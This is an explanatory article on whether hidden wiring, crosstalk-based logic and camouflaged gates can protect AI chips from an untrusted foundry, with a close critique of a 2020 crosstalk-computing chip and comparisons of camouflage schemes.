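# Can hidden wiring protect an AI chip from its manufacturer? Hardware trojans, obscurity and the untrusted foundry

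## What a foundry receives and what it could do with it

Most companies that design computer chips are fabless, meaning they have no fabrication plant of their own. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, works this way. The foundry, often in another country, receives a complete description of the product, and the designer has limited means of checking what comes back. Hardware security researchers who want to work out what a foundry could do in the worst case call it "untrusted", an assumption that doesn't imply any wrongdoing.

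Some researchers propose to protect a chip from its manufacturer by hiding the chip's function in the wiring. In their circuits, the logic comes from electrical coupling between neighbouring wires, so someone inspecting the wires does not see familiar gates. They call this security by obscurity, which means protection that depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works. Most security engineers use the phrase as a criticism. Whether such hiding helps against a foundry depends on two easily confused questions, whether the foundry can read the hidden function and whether it can alter the chip.

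### From netlist to packaged chip

Engineers write a chip's design as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and usually buy some blocks from outside vendors. Synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and the connections between them but not their positions. (A gate is a small group of transistors that computes one simple function, such as AND or OR.) Placement and routing software then gives every transistor and wire a location. The result is the layout file, a geometric description of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII or OASIS format. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps and notes that some companies do all of them themselves, while others pay an external design house, which then sees the netlist or even the source code.

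The foundry receives the layout file. The foundry or a separate mask house uses it to make masks, the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. One wafer carries many copies of the chip. Workers test the copies, cut the wafer apart and package the good ones. Testers need input patterns and the correct outputs, and designers add circuitry that lets testers see the chip's internal state. Next, during provisioning, someone loads data into the finished chip, including cryptographic keys. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, treats provisioning as a separate stage. Provisioning matters here because a secret loaded at that stage never appeared in the layout file.

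| Stage | What exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Source code, netlist | Fabless company, sometimes an external design house |
| Physical design | Layout file | Fabless company or design house |
| Mask making | Layout data, masks | Foundry or mask house |
| Wafer manufacture | Layout file, masks, wafers | Foundry |
| Test | Chips, test patterns, expected outputs | Foundry or test company |
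| Packaging | Finished chips | Foundry or packaging company |
| Provisioning | Finished chips, keys and other data | Fabless company or its contractor |
| Use | Working chip | Buyer |

People outside the foundry's management can also gain access to the design. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists a rogue process engineer and someone who intercepts the file transfer among the possible attackers, so an attack is possible even if the foundry is honest.

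### Transistors, wires and the capacitance between them

A chip's transistors are tiny switches in the surface of the silicon, and its wiring sits above them. The wiring consists of metal layers, often a dozen or more, with insulator between the wires and vertical plugs called vias joining one layer to the next. The lowest layers hold the finest wires and mostly connect near neighbours, while the upper layers are thicker and carry power and long-distance signals. Engineers call the stages that make the transistors the front end of line (FEOL) and those that make the wiring the back end of line (BEOL). A designer can in principle use a different manufacturer for each.

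Two wires that run side by side form a small capacitor, whether or not anybody wants one. When the voltage on one wire changes, it disturbs the voltage on the other. This property is coupling capacitance, and the disturbance is crosstalk. For a floating wire, one that no transistor is holding at a fixed voltage, the disturbance follows from a ratio:

$$\Delta V_{\text{floating}} = \Delta V_{\text{neighbour}} \times \frac{C_c}{C_c + C_g}$$

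Here $C_c$ is the capacitance between the two wires and $C_g$ is the capacitance between the floating wire and everything else. If $C_g$ is three times $C_c$, a one-volt change on the neighbouring wire moves the floating wire by a quarter of a volt. A longer parallel run raises $C_c$ and a wider gap lowers it. In an ordinary chip, crosstalk is unwanted because it delays signals and occasionally corrupts them.

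Before sending a chip design to the foundry, designers routinely calculate the resistances and capacitances of its wires from the layout, a step called parasitic extraction. The software combines the shapes and spacings of the wires with the thickness and electrical properties of each layer. It produces a netlist with the electrical values attached, which engineers then simulate. The foundry supplies the layer data, since it knows its own process best, and it receives the wire shapes from its customer, so it has both inputs. If a secret consists of how close certain wires run to each other, the foundry is better equipped than anyone except the designer to compute it.

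### What a dishonest foundry could want

A foundry might want to copy the design to sell it or learn from it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) notes that a foundry can extract the netlist directly from the GDSII file. Understanding the netlist takes more work, because it lists millions of gates without the names, comments and block structure that the engineers had. According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, existing tools only partly automate that work.

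A foundry can overproduce a chip without understanding the design, by running extra wafers from masks it already has and selling the surplus. The extra chips have the same specification as the legitimate ones, but the seller has little reason to test them properly.

A foundry might have the narrower aim of reading a stored secret, such as a key, an identifier or a table of numbers. It can get the secret from the layout only if the designer put it there before manufacture.

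The remaining aim is to insert a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuitry that might leak data or shut the chip down on some signal. Sisejkovic and colleagues sort trojans by whether the attacker has to understand the design first. To stop a processor when it runs a particular sequence of instructions, an attacker must find the circuit that decodes instructions. An attacker can corrupt an arbitrary wire without knowing what the chip is for, but the damage would be random, might never occur, and would be easier to notice. Hidden logic could make the targeted trojan harder to insert, but it would not hinder the untargeted one.

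To estimate roughly who could do the most harm, the same study scores each attacker's effort as $E = \kappa/\tau$ and impact as $I = \tau\delta$. The reverse-engineering effort $\kappa$ runs from 1 for source code to 5 for a finished device; $\tau$ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one; $\delta$ is 2 for an attacker with direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. A foundry employee who changes the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact. A reseller who swaps finished devices for infected ones scores 2.5 and 2. An external design house that works on source code scores 0.5 and 4, the worst combination in the study. These scales are guesses, and dividing the effort by two because a workplace is untrusted is debatable, so the ranking is probably more useful than the values.

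NIST's white paper also ranks the designer as a greater trojan threat than the manufacturer. On its ten-point scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. The score drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Rekhi and colleagues reason that a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect, while a designer knows which rare input would make a good trigger.

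Researchers have built trojans in silicon to show that they work, but as of January 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real product. They add that a company that found one might not disclose it, which makes the lack of confirmed cases weaker evidence that none exist.

A buyer who has only the finished chip has a much harder time seeing the design than the foundry does. The buyer has to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer, and reconstruct from the pictures what the foundry had as a file. The buyer also can't change the circuitry, because the chip has already been made. But the buyer can feed inputs to a working chip and record the outputs. A foundry making a design for the first time has no working copy, though it can later buy one on the open market or cooperate with somebody who has one. Rekhi and colleagues rate such cooperation as more dangerous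 than either party alone, partly because a large foundry has seen designs from all over the world and can recognise familiar structures.

Defences differ in which of these attackers they address. According to the survey *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019), camouflaging, which disguises gates, is normally aimed at the buyer and requires a trusted foundry, whereas logic locking, which makes the circuit depend on a key, is usually meant for cases where neither is trusted. A defence that hinders a buyer with a microscope may therefore do nothing to hinder the foundry.

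### A secret design and a secret key

The classic objection to obscurity comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy must be able to get hold of it without causing trouble. The security has to lie in the key, a short value that the users choose and can change. The requirement is practical because systems do end up in enemy hands through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering, as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* points out.

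Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should plan as if the enemy already has the design. It doesn't require them to publish it. For a fabless company worried about its foundry, the assumption is true, because the company sends the foundry the layout file.

Each chip can also have its own key, so one leak need not expose the rest. The owner can load the key after manufacture and, on many chips, replace it later. A secret design is the same in every copy, and changing it requires new masks, which cost many millions of dollars for advanced chips.

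Obscurity can still have some value. Sisejkovic and colleagues allow that anything that makes reverse engineering harder might deter an attacker who needs to understand the design, and a year's delay could be useful for a chip that sells for three years. But judging that value requires an estimate of how much effort the particular attacker would need, and a foundry starts well ahead of everyone else because it has the layout and the process data.

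### Model weights and control logic

An AI chip might have to protect a model's weights or its own control logic. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the network's structure can run the model. Control logic is the circuitry that determines what the chip does and under what conditions. It decodes instructions, schedules work and controls access to memory. On many chips it also checks the software at start-up and handles cryptographic keys.

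In an ordinary AI accelerator, a processor specialised for neural networks, the weights are stored in memory chips beside the processor and pass through smaller on-chip memories as the computation needs them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the tens or hundreds of megabytes of memory typically found on the processor itself. The operator loads the weights after the foundry has shipped the chip, and can later load a different model, so the layout file describes the memory cells but not the weights they will hold.

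Most of an accelerator's control logic is built into its transistors and wires, so the layout file the foundry receives contains it. The rest runs as software loaded later. An ordinary accelerator's layout file does not contain the model's weights, so the foundry cannot read them from it, but the foundry could in principle alter the circuits that will handle them. If a chip has hardwired weights, meaning that the model's parameters are part of its physical structure, the layout file also contains the model.

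### A few foundries, and the American search for trusted ones

A designer who distrusts one foundry has few others to turn to. In June 2025 Rekhi and colleagues described most chip design companies as fabless and reliant on offshore foundries, above all for the most advanced processes. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung held 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. 蘇 also reports that processors for AI servers kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full. The market shares cover old processes as well as new ones, so an AI chip designer probably has even fewer alternatives than they suggest.

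The US Department of Defense has tried for two decades to maintain a supply of chips it can trust. Its Trusted Foundry Program began as an arrangement with IBM, and in 2007 the department opened it to other suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, manages the programme and accredits suppliers. In 2016 the programme still depended heavily on two GlobalFoundries plants, in Burlington and East Fishkill. *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, reported that no alternative to this model existed. According to a U.S. Air Force briefing, the military can meet its needs only by continuing to buy from the commercial supply chain.

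The effort widened in 2026, when the Defense Microelectronics Activity invited bids from companies with production-ready foundries in the United States, under contracts worth up to $500 million in total (Jamison 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). In July, Intel's foundry business completed a defence-backed prototype programme on 18A, its advanced manufacturing process, according to Hsiao (2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*).

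On August 25 the National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips in 18 categories, along with the first of three planned reports on how to counter them. According to a commentary by the chip-technology company Rambus, defence programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should carry out additional checks if any of the work is done by anyone else. The guidance mostly covers tampering and generally leaves confidentiality to other rules, so a chip could pass every check in it even if the foundry knew the whole design.

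## The 65-nanometre crosstalk chip: logic made from coupling between wires

In *Crosstalk Noise based Configurable Computing*, Macha, Iqbal and colleagues (2020), engineers at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, reported a small working chip whose gates compute with crosstalk. Transistors are getting harder to shrink, so their first aim was to fit more logic into the same area by using the wires for some of the computing. They also cited security as an advantage.

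### How a crosstalk gate computes

In an ordinary gate, transistors act as switches that connect the output either to the power supply or to ground. A two-input NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, has two transistors in series on the ground side and two in parallel on the supply side. A NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, has the opposite arrangement, so anyone who can see how the transistors are connected can tell which gate it is.

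A crosstalk gate has the same arrangement of transistors whichever of these two functions it computes. Its inputs travel on aggressors, the usual engineering term for wires that cause interference. A wire called the victim runs between the aggressors and picks up the interference.

The gate alternates between two phases. In the discharge phase, a transistor connects the victim to ground, which clears the charge left from the last calculation. The inputs also start at 0 volts. In the evaluation phase, the transistor switches off and leaves the victim floating. Each input with the value 1 then rises to the supply voltage and pulls the victim's voltage up a little through the capacitance between them. Inputs with the value 0 stay at 0 volts and don't raise the victim's voltage.

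The victim now has an intermediate voltage that depends on how many inputs rose and how strongly each one couples to it. An inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, converts this voltage into a clean digital signal. If the victim is above the inverter's switching voltage, the output is 0; otherwise it is 1. With strong coupling, one rising input is enough to cross the switching voltage, and the gate is a NOR. With weaker coupling, both inputs have to rise, and the gate is a NAND. A second inverter turns the NOR into an OR and the NAND into an AND. The NAND needs three transistors, compared with four in an ordinary chip, and the AND needs five.

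The group's earliest circuits had no inverter. Macha (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Crosstalk Computing*, explains that connecting such a gate to others lowered the victim's voltage, so a gate that worked alone could fail in a larger circuit. Macha compares the version with an inverter to a perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron. The capacitances are the weights, the victim adds up the weighted inputs, and the inverter applies the threshold. The analogy also explains why a basic crosstalk gate, like a single perceptron, cannot compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Macha adds transistors to get around this.

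Chaining the gates takes some care, because an input counts as 1 only if it rises during the evaluation phase. A NAND gate's output is already at 1 during the discharge phase. If it stays there, the input to the next gate doesn't rise and so counts as 0. The group has several fixes, including a three-transistor circuit that resets the connection and a second family of gates that responds to falling inputs.

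### A worked example

The dissertation gives the victim's voltage as

$$V_{\text{victim}} = V_{DD} \times \frac{C_1L_1 + C_2L_2 + \dots + C_nL_n}{C_T}$$

where $V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage, $C_i$ is the capacitance between input $i$ and the victim, and $L_i$ is 1 if that input rises and 0 if it doesn't. $C_T$ is the victim's total capacitance, including the part that belongs to the inverter and the discharge transistor.

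Suppose a gate has two ordinary inputs, A and B, and a third, the control input. Each couples to the victim with 1 femtofarad (fF, a millionth of a billionth of a farad). The victim has another 1 fF to ground, so $C_T$ is 4 fF. With a 1-volt supply, each rising input adds 0.25 volts to the victim's voltage. The inverter switches at 0.4 volts and a second inverter follows it, so the final output is 1 whenever the victim is above 0.4 volts.

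| Control | Inputs A and B | Victim voltage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both 0 | 0 V | 0 |
| 0 | One is 1 | 0.25 V | 0 |
| 0 | Both 1 | 0.5 V | 1 |
| 1 | Both 0 | 0.25 V | 0 |
| 1 | One is 1 | 0.5 V | 1 |
| 1 | Both 1 | 0.75 V | 1 |

The output is 1 when at least two of the three wires rise, which makes this a majority gate. When the control is 0, both A and B have to be 1, so the gate computes AND. When the control is 1, it supplies one of the two rises, so either A or B is enough and the gate computes OR. The group calls such circuits polymorphic because a signal can change their function while the chip is running.

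### A discrepancy in the control wire's capacitance

The 2020 paper gives the control wire twice the capacitance of each input, which doesn't work in this model. The total capacitance would be 5 fF, and each ordinary input would add 0.2 volts. The control alone would raise the victim to 0.4 volts, the same as A and B together, so it could switch the gate by itself at any switching voltage low enough for A and B to switch it together. With the control at 1, the gate would output 1 whatever A and B were.

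The group's other publications give the two-input gate's control wire the same capacitance as each input. Two 2018 papers do this, *Crosstalk based Fine-Grained Reconfiguration Techniques for Polymorphic Circuits* by Macha, Geedipally and colleagues and *A New Paradigm for Fault-Tolerant Computing with Interconnect Crosstalks* by Macha, Repalle and colleagues. The dissertation's design table also gives all three wires 1 fF each. Doubling the control wire's capacitance is correct for the three-input version, where the control has to stand in for two inputs to turn a three-way AND into a three-way OR.

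The 2020 paper probably carried the number over from the three-input gate by mistake. Its sentence about the two-input gate closely resembles the dissertation's sentence about the three-input one. It also states that the control lowers the coupling needed from two units to one, which is what a control of one unit would do. The silicon points the same way: in Macha's measurements, the gate output 0 when the control was 1 and both inputs were 0. A doubled control would have produced a 1. (The dissertation has a slip of its own, a sentence that swaps the AND and OR settings and contradicts the table beside it.)

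### Silicon measurements and simulations

TSMC made the chip on its 65-nanometre process, on a wafer shared with other customers' designs. The chip is one millimetre square and holds 16 crosstalk circuits. The researchers touched probes to its contacts and applied 1-volt square waves at 10 kilohertz. They published measurements for an AND gate, an OR gate and a gate that switches between the two, and all three gave the right outputs. A 10-kilohertz signal is a hundred thousand times slower than the clock of a one-gigahertz processor, so the test didn't show whether the logic works at processor speeds. The figures for power and performance all come from simulation.

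According to Macha, the couplings on this chip were NMOS capacitors, which are transistors wired to act as capacitors, though the paper's title suggests otherwise. They sit in the surface of the silicon, not in the wiring above it, and they took up extra area. Macha describes the result as a proof of concept. The dissertation leaves couplings made from neighbouring wires to future research, on the grounds that they need new structures and materials. The chip therefore confirms that capacitive coupling can compute, but its gates' functions were not hidden in the spacing of wires.

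| Circuit | Process | Evidence | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and switchable AND/OR gates | 65 nm | Measured | Correct outputs at 10 kHz | Macha |
| NAND gate | 180, 65, 32 and 7 nm | Simulated | About 42.5% less power, 34% faster on average | Macha and colleagues |
| Switchable multiplier, sorter and adder | 16 nm | Simulated | 155 transistors against 408, 62% less energy, 12% less delay | Macha |
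| Three benchmark circuits | 7 nm | Simulated | 23% to 62% fewer transistors, 58% less power on average | Macha and colleagues |

Every simulated row compares the crosstalk design with CMOS, the standard style of digital circuit. The 2020 abstract gives the 7-nanometre gains as 48 percent in density, 57 percent in power and 10 percent in performance "in the best case", but the density and performance figures are not the best cases. The 48 percent is the average for three benchmark circuits, which used 62, 59 and 23 percent fewer transistors. The 10 percent is the lower of the two speed gains given in the text; another of the circuits ran 53 percent faster.

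"Density" here also means the number of transistors, not the area. A crosstalk gate needs room for its capacitances, which took up extra silicon on the real chip. The savings also depend on the CMOS design chosen for comparison. For a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, the paper compares 13 crosstalk transistors with 40 in CMOS, but a common textbook CMOS design uses 28. For the switchable circuits, the CMOS version contains a separate circuit for each function and a selector to choose among them, which takes many transistors. Some simple gates did worse than CMOS. Macha's simulated NOR gate, for example, used 28.5 percent more energy.

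Manufacturing variation limits how many inputs a gate can have. In Macha's simulations of the 65-nanometre process, the inverter's switching voltage could vary over a range of about 105 millivolts with manufacturing differences and temperature. A two-input gate can tolerate this because its possible victim voltages are about 400 millivolts apart, so the switching voltage can sit 200 millivolts from either one. A five-input gate has a margin of only about 100 millivolts, and Macha left such gates off the chip.

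These circuits are far simpler than an AI processor. The switchable multiplier, sorter and adder works on two-bit numbers, whereas Nvidia's A100, which the dissertation cites, has 54.2 billion transistors. The researchers routed their chip by hand, and Macha lists automatic design tools for crosstalk logic among the work still to be done.

### The security claim and its supports

According to the 2020 paper's abstract, computing by coupling, along with programmability, provides "the foundations for better scalability, and security by obscurity". The abstract also mentions "the growing cyber threat in fabless manufacturing era", which suggests that the group had foundries in mind, among others. The body of the paper refers more generally to counterfeiting and reverse engineering.

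Part of the case is that an AND gate and an OR gate share one circuit diagram, so someone who traces the connections learns little about which is which. But the gates differ physically. In the dissertation's 16-nanometre designs, an AND gate has couplings of 0.8 fF and an OR gate has couplings of 4 fF, and the transistors in their inverters have different proportions. If the insulator is the same throughout, the OR gate's wires would have to run alongside each other for a greater distance or sit closer together, and either difference is visible in a layout.

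Macha suggests putting a different insulator between the OR gate's wires that gives more capacitance in the same space, so that the two gates could have the same footprint. This might well slow down a buyer who photographs the finished chip, as camouflaged gates are supposed to. But a foundry would need instructions on which insulator to put where.

The paper also argues from run-time reconfiguration, the ability to switch gates between functions while the chip is working. It says an earlier work showed that a dynamically configurable system is "the hardest to hack". That work is a patent on early laptops, *Dynamically configurable portable computer system*, by Garner, Boone and Cepulis, granted to Compaq in 1991. A user with an external floppy disk drive at the office but not at home had to reset switches or run a set-up program after each move. The invention checks at power-on which drives,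 modem and ports are present, compares them with the stored settings, and updates the settings automatically.

"Configurable" in the patent refers to disk drives and communication ports, which are configurable to save the user trouble. The patent offers no evidence that reconfigurable logic gates resist attack. The citation is unlikely to be a numbering error in one paper, because Macha's dissertation cites the same patent for the same claim. The dissertation adds a second reference, a 2020 paper by Rangarajan and others on camouflage with polymorphic devices. That paper is relevant, but findings about other devices would not automatically apply to crosstalk gates.

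Neither the 2020 paper nor the dissertation defines an attacker or reports an attempt at reverse engineering. They don't say whether someone trying to learn the design has the layout file, a microscope, a working chip or all of these. The paper refers readers to a supplement for circuit design, signal integrity, measurement methods and the benchmark circuits, but mentions no attack test there. Repalle's 2019 master's thesis on building the chip's gates, *Design and Practical Realization of Polymorphic Crosstalk Circuits Using 65nm TSMC PDK*, names hardware security as one of several possible applications. The abstract of a later article, *A review of crosstalk polymorphic circuits and their scalability*, repeats the phrase "security by obscurity" and the 7-nanometre gains, but doesn't name an attacker either.

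The closest thing to a security experiment is a simulation in the dissertation about differential power analysis, an attack that measures a chip's power use over many operations to find patterns that reveal a secret such as a key. Macha plotted the power drawn by crosstalk and CMOS gates given the same inputs. The crosstalk gates drew power more continuously and evenly, and Macha concluded that they could be immune to the attack.

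That seems too strong. The output of a crosstalk AND gate returns to 0 in every discharge phase and then rises only if the answer is 1, so its power use may still depend on the data. Macha compared the plots but did not try to recover a secret from them. In any case, the attack requires a working chip, and resisting it would be little evidence of what a foundry could learn from the design.

Macha also proposes using a gate's spare functions as a watermark. The owner could show that a suspicious chip was copied by switching it into a mode that only the original design should have. This could help in a dispute with a dishonest foundry, but only after the copying had happened. The foundry could copy the watermark along with the rest of the design without deciphering any of it.

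### What the foundry knows about the couplings

The main objection to crosstalk logic as a defence against the foundry is that the foundry makes the capacitances that determine whether a gate is, for example, an AND. The foundry can read the length and spacing of the wires from the layout file, and it deposits the insulator itself. The chip that the group built is even easier to interpret, because its NMOS capacitors are ordinary components whose sizes appear in the layout.

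The foundry could work out what the gates do by ordinary methods, because parasitic extraction would give it the capacitances. The group extracted them from its own layouts with standard commercial software, then simulated the result to check that each gate behaved correctly. Repalle describes the same routine.

The need for reliability works against secrecy here. A gate has to keep working when the inverter's switching voltage drifts by a tenth of a volt, so its designer has to keep the possible victim voltages well apart. A rough estimate of the capacitances would probably be enough to tell an AND from an OR. If the designer made the differences subtler, ordinary manufacturing variation would start to produce wrong answers.

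The foundry would still have some extra work, because software that recognises gates by their transistors would not recognise crosstalk gates until somebody adapted it. A foundry with no particular interest in the design might not bother. But most of the work would be in the first attempt, since the adapted software should also work on later designs in the same style.

Crosstalk logic offers even less protection against alteration. The group's publications don't discuss a foundry that changes the circuit, and the gates contain no mechanism for checking that the foundry made them as drawn. If the logic did hinder a targeted trojan, it would do so only while it remained unfamiliar.

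### Control values that are not in the layout

A defender of the design could reply that the layout doesn't have to determine which function a switchable gate computes. The layout shows a gate that computes AND when its control is 0 and OR when its control is 1. If the owner chooses the control value after manufacture, the foundry cannot read it from the layout file. With $n$ such gates, each with an independent control, there are $2^n$ possible settings, or about 18 billion billion for 64 gates.

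This is a good reply, and the objection about capacitances doesn't answer it. But it requires somebody to load the control values after manufacture and keep them secret, whereas the controls in the group's publications mostly let one circuit do several jobs in turn or take over from a part that has failed. When a processor switches a block from adding to multiplying, other circuits on the chip generate the control signals, and those circuits are also in the layout that the manufacturer receives.

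Also, the circuit that can multiply, sort or add has 16 switchable gates but only four settings, because two control signals enter from outside and an on-chip circuit derives three more from those two. Three of the settings select the three functions, and a foundry could simulate all four.

Even when the controls are independent, the number of settings can overstate the uncertainty. Macha describes a chain of three gates with four control signals and lists sixteen functions, one for each setting, but only eight are distinct. The chain can invert either input, choose between AND and OR, and invert the output, and two settings produce each function. For example, inverting both inputs of an AND gate gives the same result as inverting the output of an OR gate. Someone trying to identify the function would need to find only one of its two settings.

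If the owner kept a control value secret, that value would be a key, and the chip would be an example of logic locking. Its safety would depend on how many independent values there were, where the chip stored them, and whether someone with a working chip could deduce them. The 2020 paper and the dissertation specify none of these.

The secrecy would not come from crosstalk either, because a foundry would know just as much about the missing value if the gates were ordinary ones. An ordinary circuit can contain an AND gate, an OR gate and a selector, and let a stored value choose between them. In the group's own comparison, that takes 18 transistors, against 5 for the crosstalk version. Crosstalk might make such gates smaller, provided the savings remain once the couplings are built from real wires that take up space.

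## Camouflaged gates and the imaging of finished chips

Crosstalk logic does little to stop a foundry from reading a design, but it could slow down somebody who has only the finished chip. Engineers can also do this with camouflage, which means building gates whose appearance does not reveal their function.

### From a packaged chip to a netlist

A buyer has to recover the netlist from the chip itself. In *Designing with Deception*, Fan, Koblah and Forte describe removing the package, stripping and photographing the layers one by one, and working out the circuit from the photographs. The analyst uses a scanning electron microscope because the features are too small for visible light. Electrons penetrate only a short way into the chip, so the analyst has to destroy each layer to see the one below. *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020) reports that a single chip could require tens of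 thousands of photographs.

Software then has to find the gates in those pictures. Designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, a library of ready-made gates, so every copy of a particular NAND gate has the same shape. A program given that shape can search for all the copies, a method called template matching. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, an analyst who doesn't know the manufacturing process may first have to reconstruct the cell library from the images, by hand or with software that looks for repeated patterns. Software also traces the wires from layer to layer to complete the netlist.

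Even a small error rate matters here. If a chip has ten million wire segments and the software gets 99.99 percent of them right, the netlist still has a thousand errors. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes one common cause: two wires that run close together without touching can look joined in a noisy image. Pictures from different microscopes also vary, so software that works on one chip may fail on the next. *SAMSEM* adapts a general-purpose image model to this task using pictures of 14 different chips.

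### Gates that look alike

Template matching works because each kind of gate has its own shape, and camouflage makes different kinds look alike. One approach uses dummy contacts. A contact is the small vertical plug that joins a transistor to the wiring above it, and a dummy contact looks the same but doesn't conduct. The designer gives several kinds of gate the same layout of transistors and contacts, and varies which contacts are dummies. One published cell of this type can be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR. Two such cells have nine possible combinations of functions, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

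Another approach changes the threshold voltage, the input voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct. The manufacturer sets it mainly through doping, adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon. Two transistors with different thresholds can have the same outline, so a picture of their shapes doesn't distinguish them.

Fan and colleagues use covert gates, a variant in which some transistors are permanently on or permanently off but look normal under a microscope. A gate that seems to have three inputs may ignore one. In their example, a half adder, which adds two bits, looks like a full adder, which also takes in a carry. They use a machine-learning model to make a whole block look like a different, plausible one, and suggest that an intrusion detector could pass for a USB controller. To their knowledge, nobody has published a successful attack on covert gates. They assume the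 attacker is a reverse engineer with a microscope.

Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) report in *Obfuscating the Interconnects* that the camouflaged cell that can be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR needs about four times the area and 5.5 times the power of an ordinary NAND gate. A threshold-based gate that other researchers built on a 65-nanometre chip needed 7.3 times the area and 9.2 times the power. Designers therefore tend to camouflage only part of a circuit.

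Partial camouflage is easier to defeat. A buyer with a second, working chip can feed it inputs and rule out every combination of gate functions that would have given different outputs. Solver software often needs surprisingly few inputs, so it can quickly narrow down the 3.5 billion combinations. Patnaik and colleagues found that only schemes covering a large part of the circuit resisted attack in their tests.

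The microscope can also detect electrical differences. In passive voltage contrast, parts of the circuit look brighter or darker depending on how they hold charge. Sugawara and others used this technique to reveal differences in doping. Patnaik and colleagues, who cite that work, thought the technique might also expose dummy contacts, though nobody had yet shown it.

### Hiding the connection itself

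In *A novel crosstalk based dynamic camouflage technique for preventing reverse engineering*, Zhan, Zheng and Huang (2024) used crosstalk to protect chips from buyers who try to reverse-engineer them. They designed an AND gate, an OR gate and a buffer (BUF), which passes its input on unchanged. Signals cross between wires by coupling, without a physical connection, so someone tracing the metal would see neither the gate's function nor the real source of its input. Unlike special doping, the technique needs no change to the manufacturing process.

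The abstract gives average simulated overheads of 3.07X for area, 1.75X for delay and 0.8X for power, compared with standard dynamic gates, which, like the Missouri group's, alternate between a preparation phase and a computing phase. These figures are probably ratios, meaning the camouflaged gates are about three times as large, take 75 percent longer and use 20 percent less power. If "overhead" means the extra amount, they are about four times as large and use 80 percent more power. In simulation, the gates also kept working across variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature.

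Zhan and colleagues name reverse engineering as the threat, and their abstract doesn't mention the foundry. That scope seems right. A missing connection misleads an analyst who assumes signals travel only along metal. But parasitic extraction would list these couplings for the foundry, as it would the Missouri group's, whether or not anyone suspected they carried signals.

### Why the foundry usually has to be trusted

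Patnaik and colleagues compared their scheme with four earlier ones and recorded whom the designer must trust under each. The table below gives their cost ratings and, in the last column, the average share of gates that each scheme could disguise in six benchmark circuits.

| What the designer disguises | Trust required | Cost | Gates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Foundry | Very high | 33% |
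| Contacts and doping | Foundry | Moderate | 58% or 68%, depending on the version |
| Doping only | Foundry | Very high | 47% |
| Vias and wires, one manufacturer | Foundry | Low | Not listed |
| Vias and wires, two manufacturers | Maker of the upper wiring only | Moderate | 100% |

All four earlier schemes assume a trustworthy foundry because the foundry has to build the disguise. A camouflaged gate looks like its neighbours but is physically different inside, so the foundry needs instructions specifying which contacts conduct and which transistors get which doping. It can use those instructions to look up what each gate does, while the buyer has to work it out with a microscope.

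The last row of the table is the exception, because Patnaik and colleagues disguise the wiring instead of the transistors. Several wires appear to lead to each input of a gate, but only one connects. The others end in dummy vias that don't conduct. The real vias can be magnesium and the dummies magnesium oxide, an idea the team took from earlier work by Chen and others. When an analyst takes the chip apart, the magnesium oxidises too, so the real vias are hard to tell from the dummies.

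This hides the connections from the foundry only under split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the transistors and lower wiring and another company makes the upper wiring. The untrusted foundry never receives the part of the layout that shows which vias are real, but the company that makes the upper wiring does, so that company has to be trustworthy. Chen's scheme used the same kind of vias with a single manufacturer, and the comparison lists it as requiring a trusted foundry. So wiring hides a design no better than doping does if the untrusted company also makes the wiring, as it would for a crosstalk chip from a single foundry.

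On average, camouflaging a whole circuit in this way increased power use by 25 percent and area by 33 percent, and reduced speed by 19 percent. These overheads are modest for the field. However, the six circuits in the coverage comparison had only about 3,000 to 16,000 gates, far fewer than an AI processor. The untrusted foundry can also still change the transistors it makes, although it would know less about what each one is for.

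### A function code that arrives later

The other way to hide a gate's function from its manufacturer is to set the function after manufacture. *ProCamo* (Kim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a paper for the DATE design conference, assumes that an attacker inside the foundry can see the entire layout. It concludes that threshold-based camouflage reveals gates' functions to the foundry, because the layout shows where the high-threshold and low-threshold transistors go.

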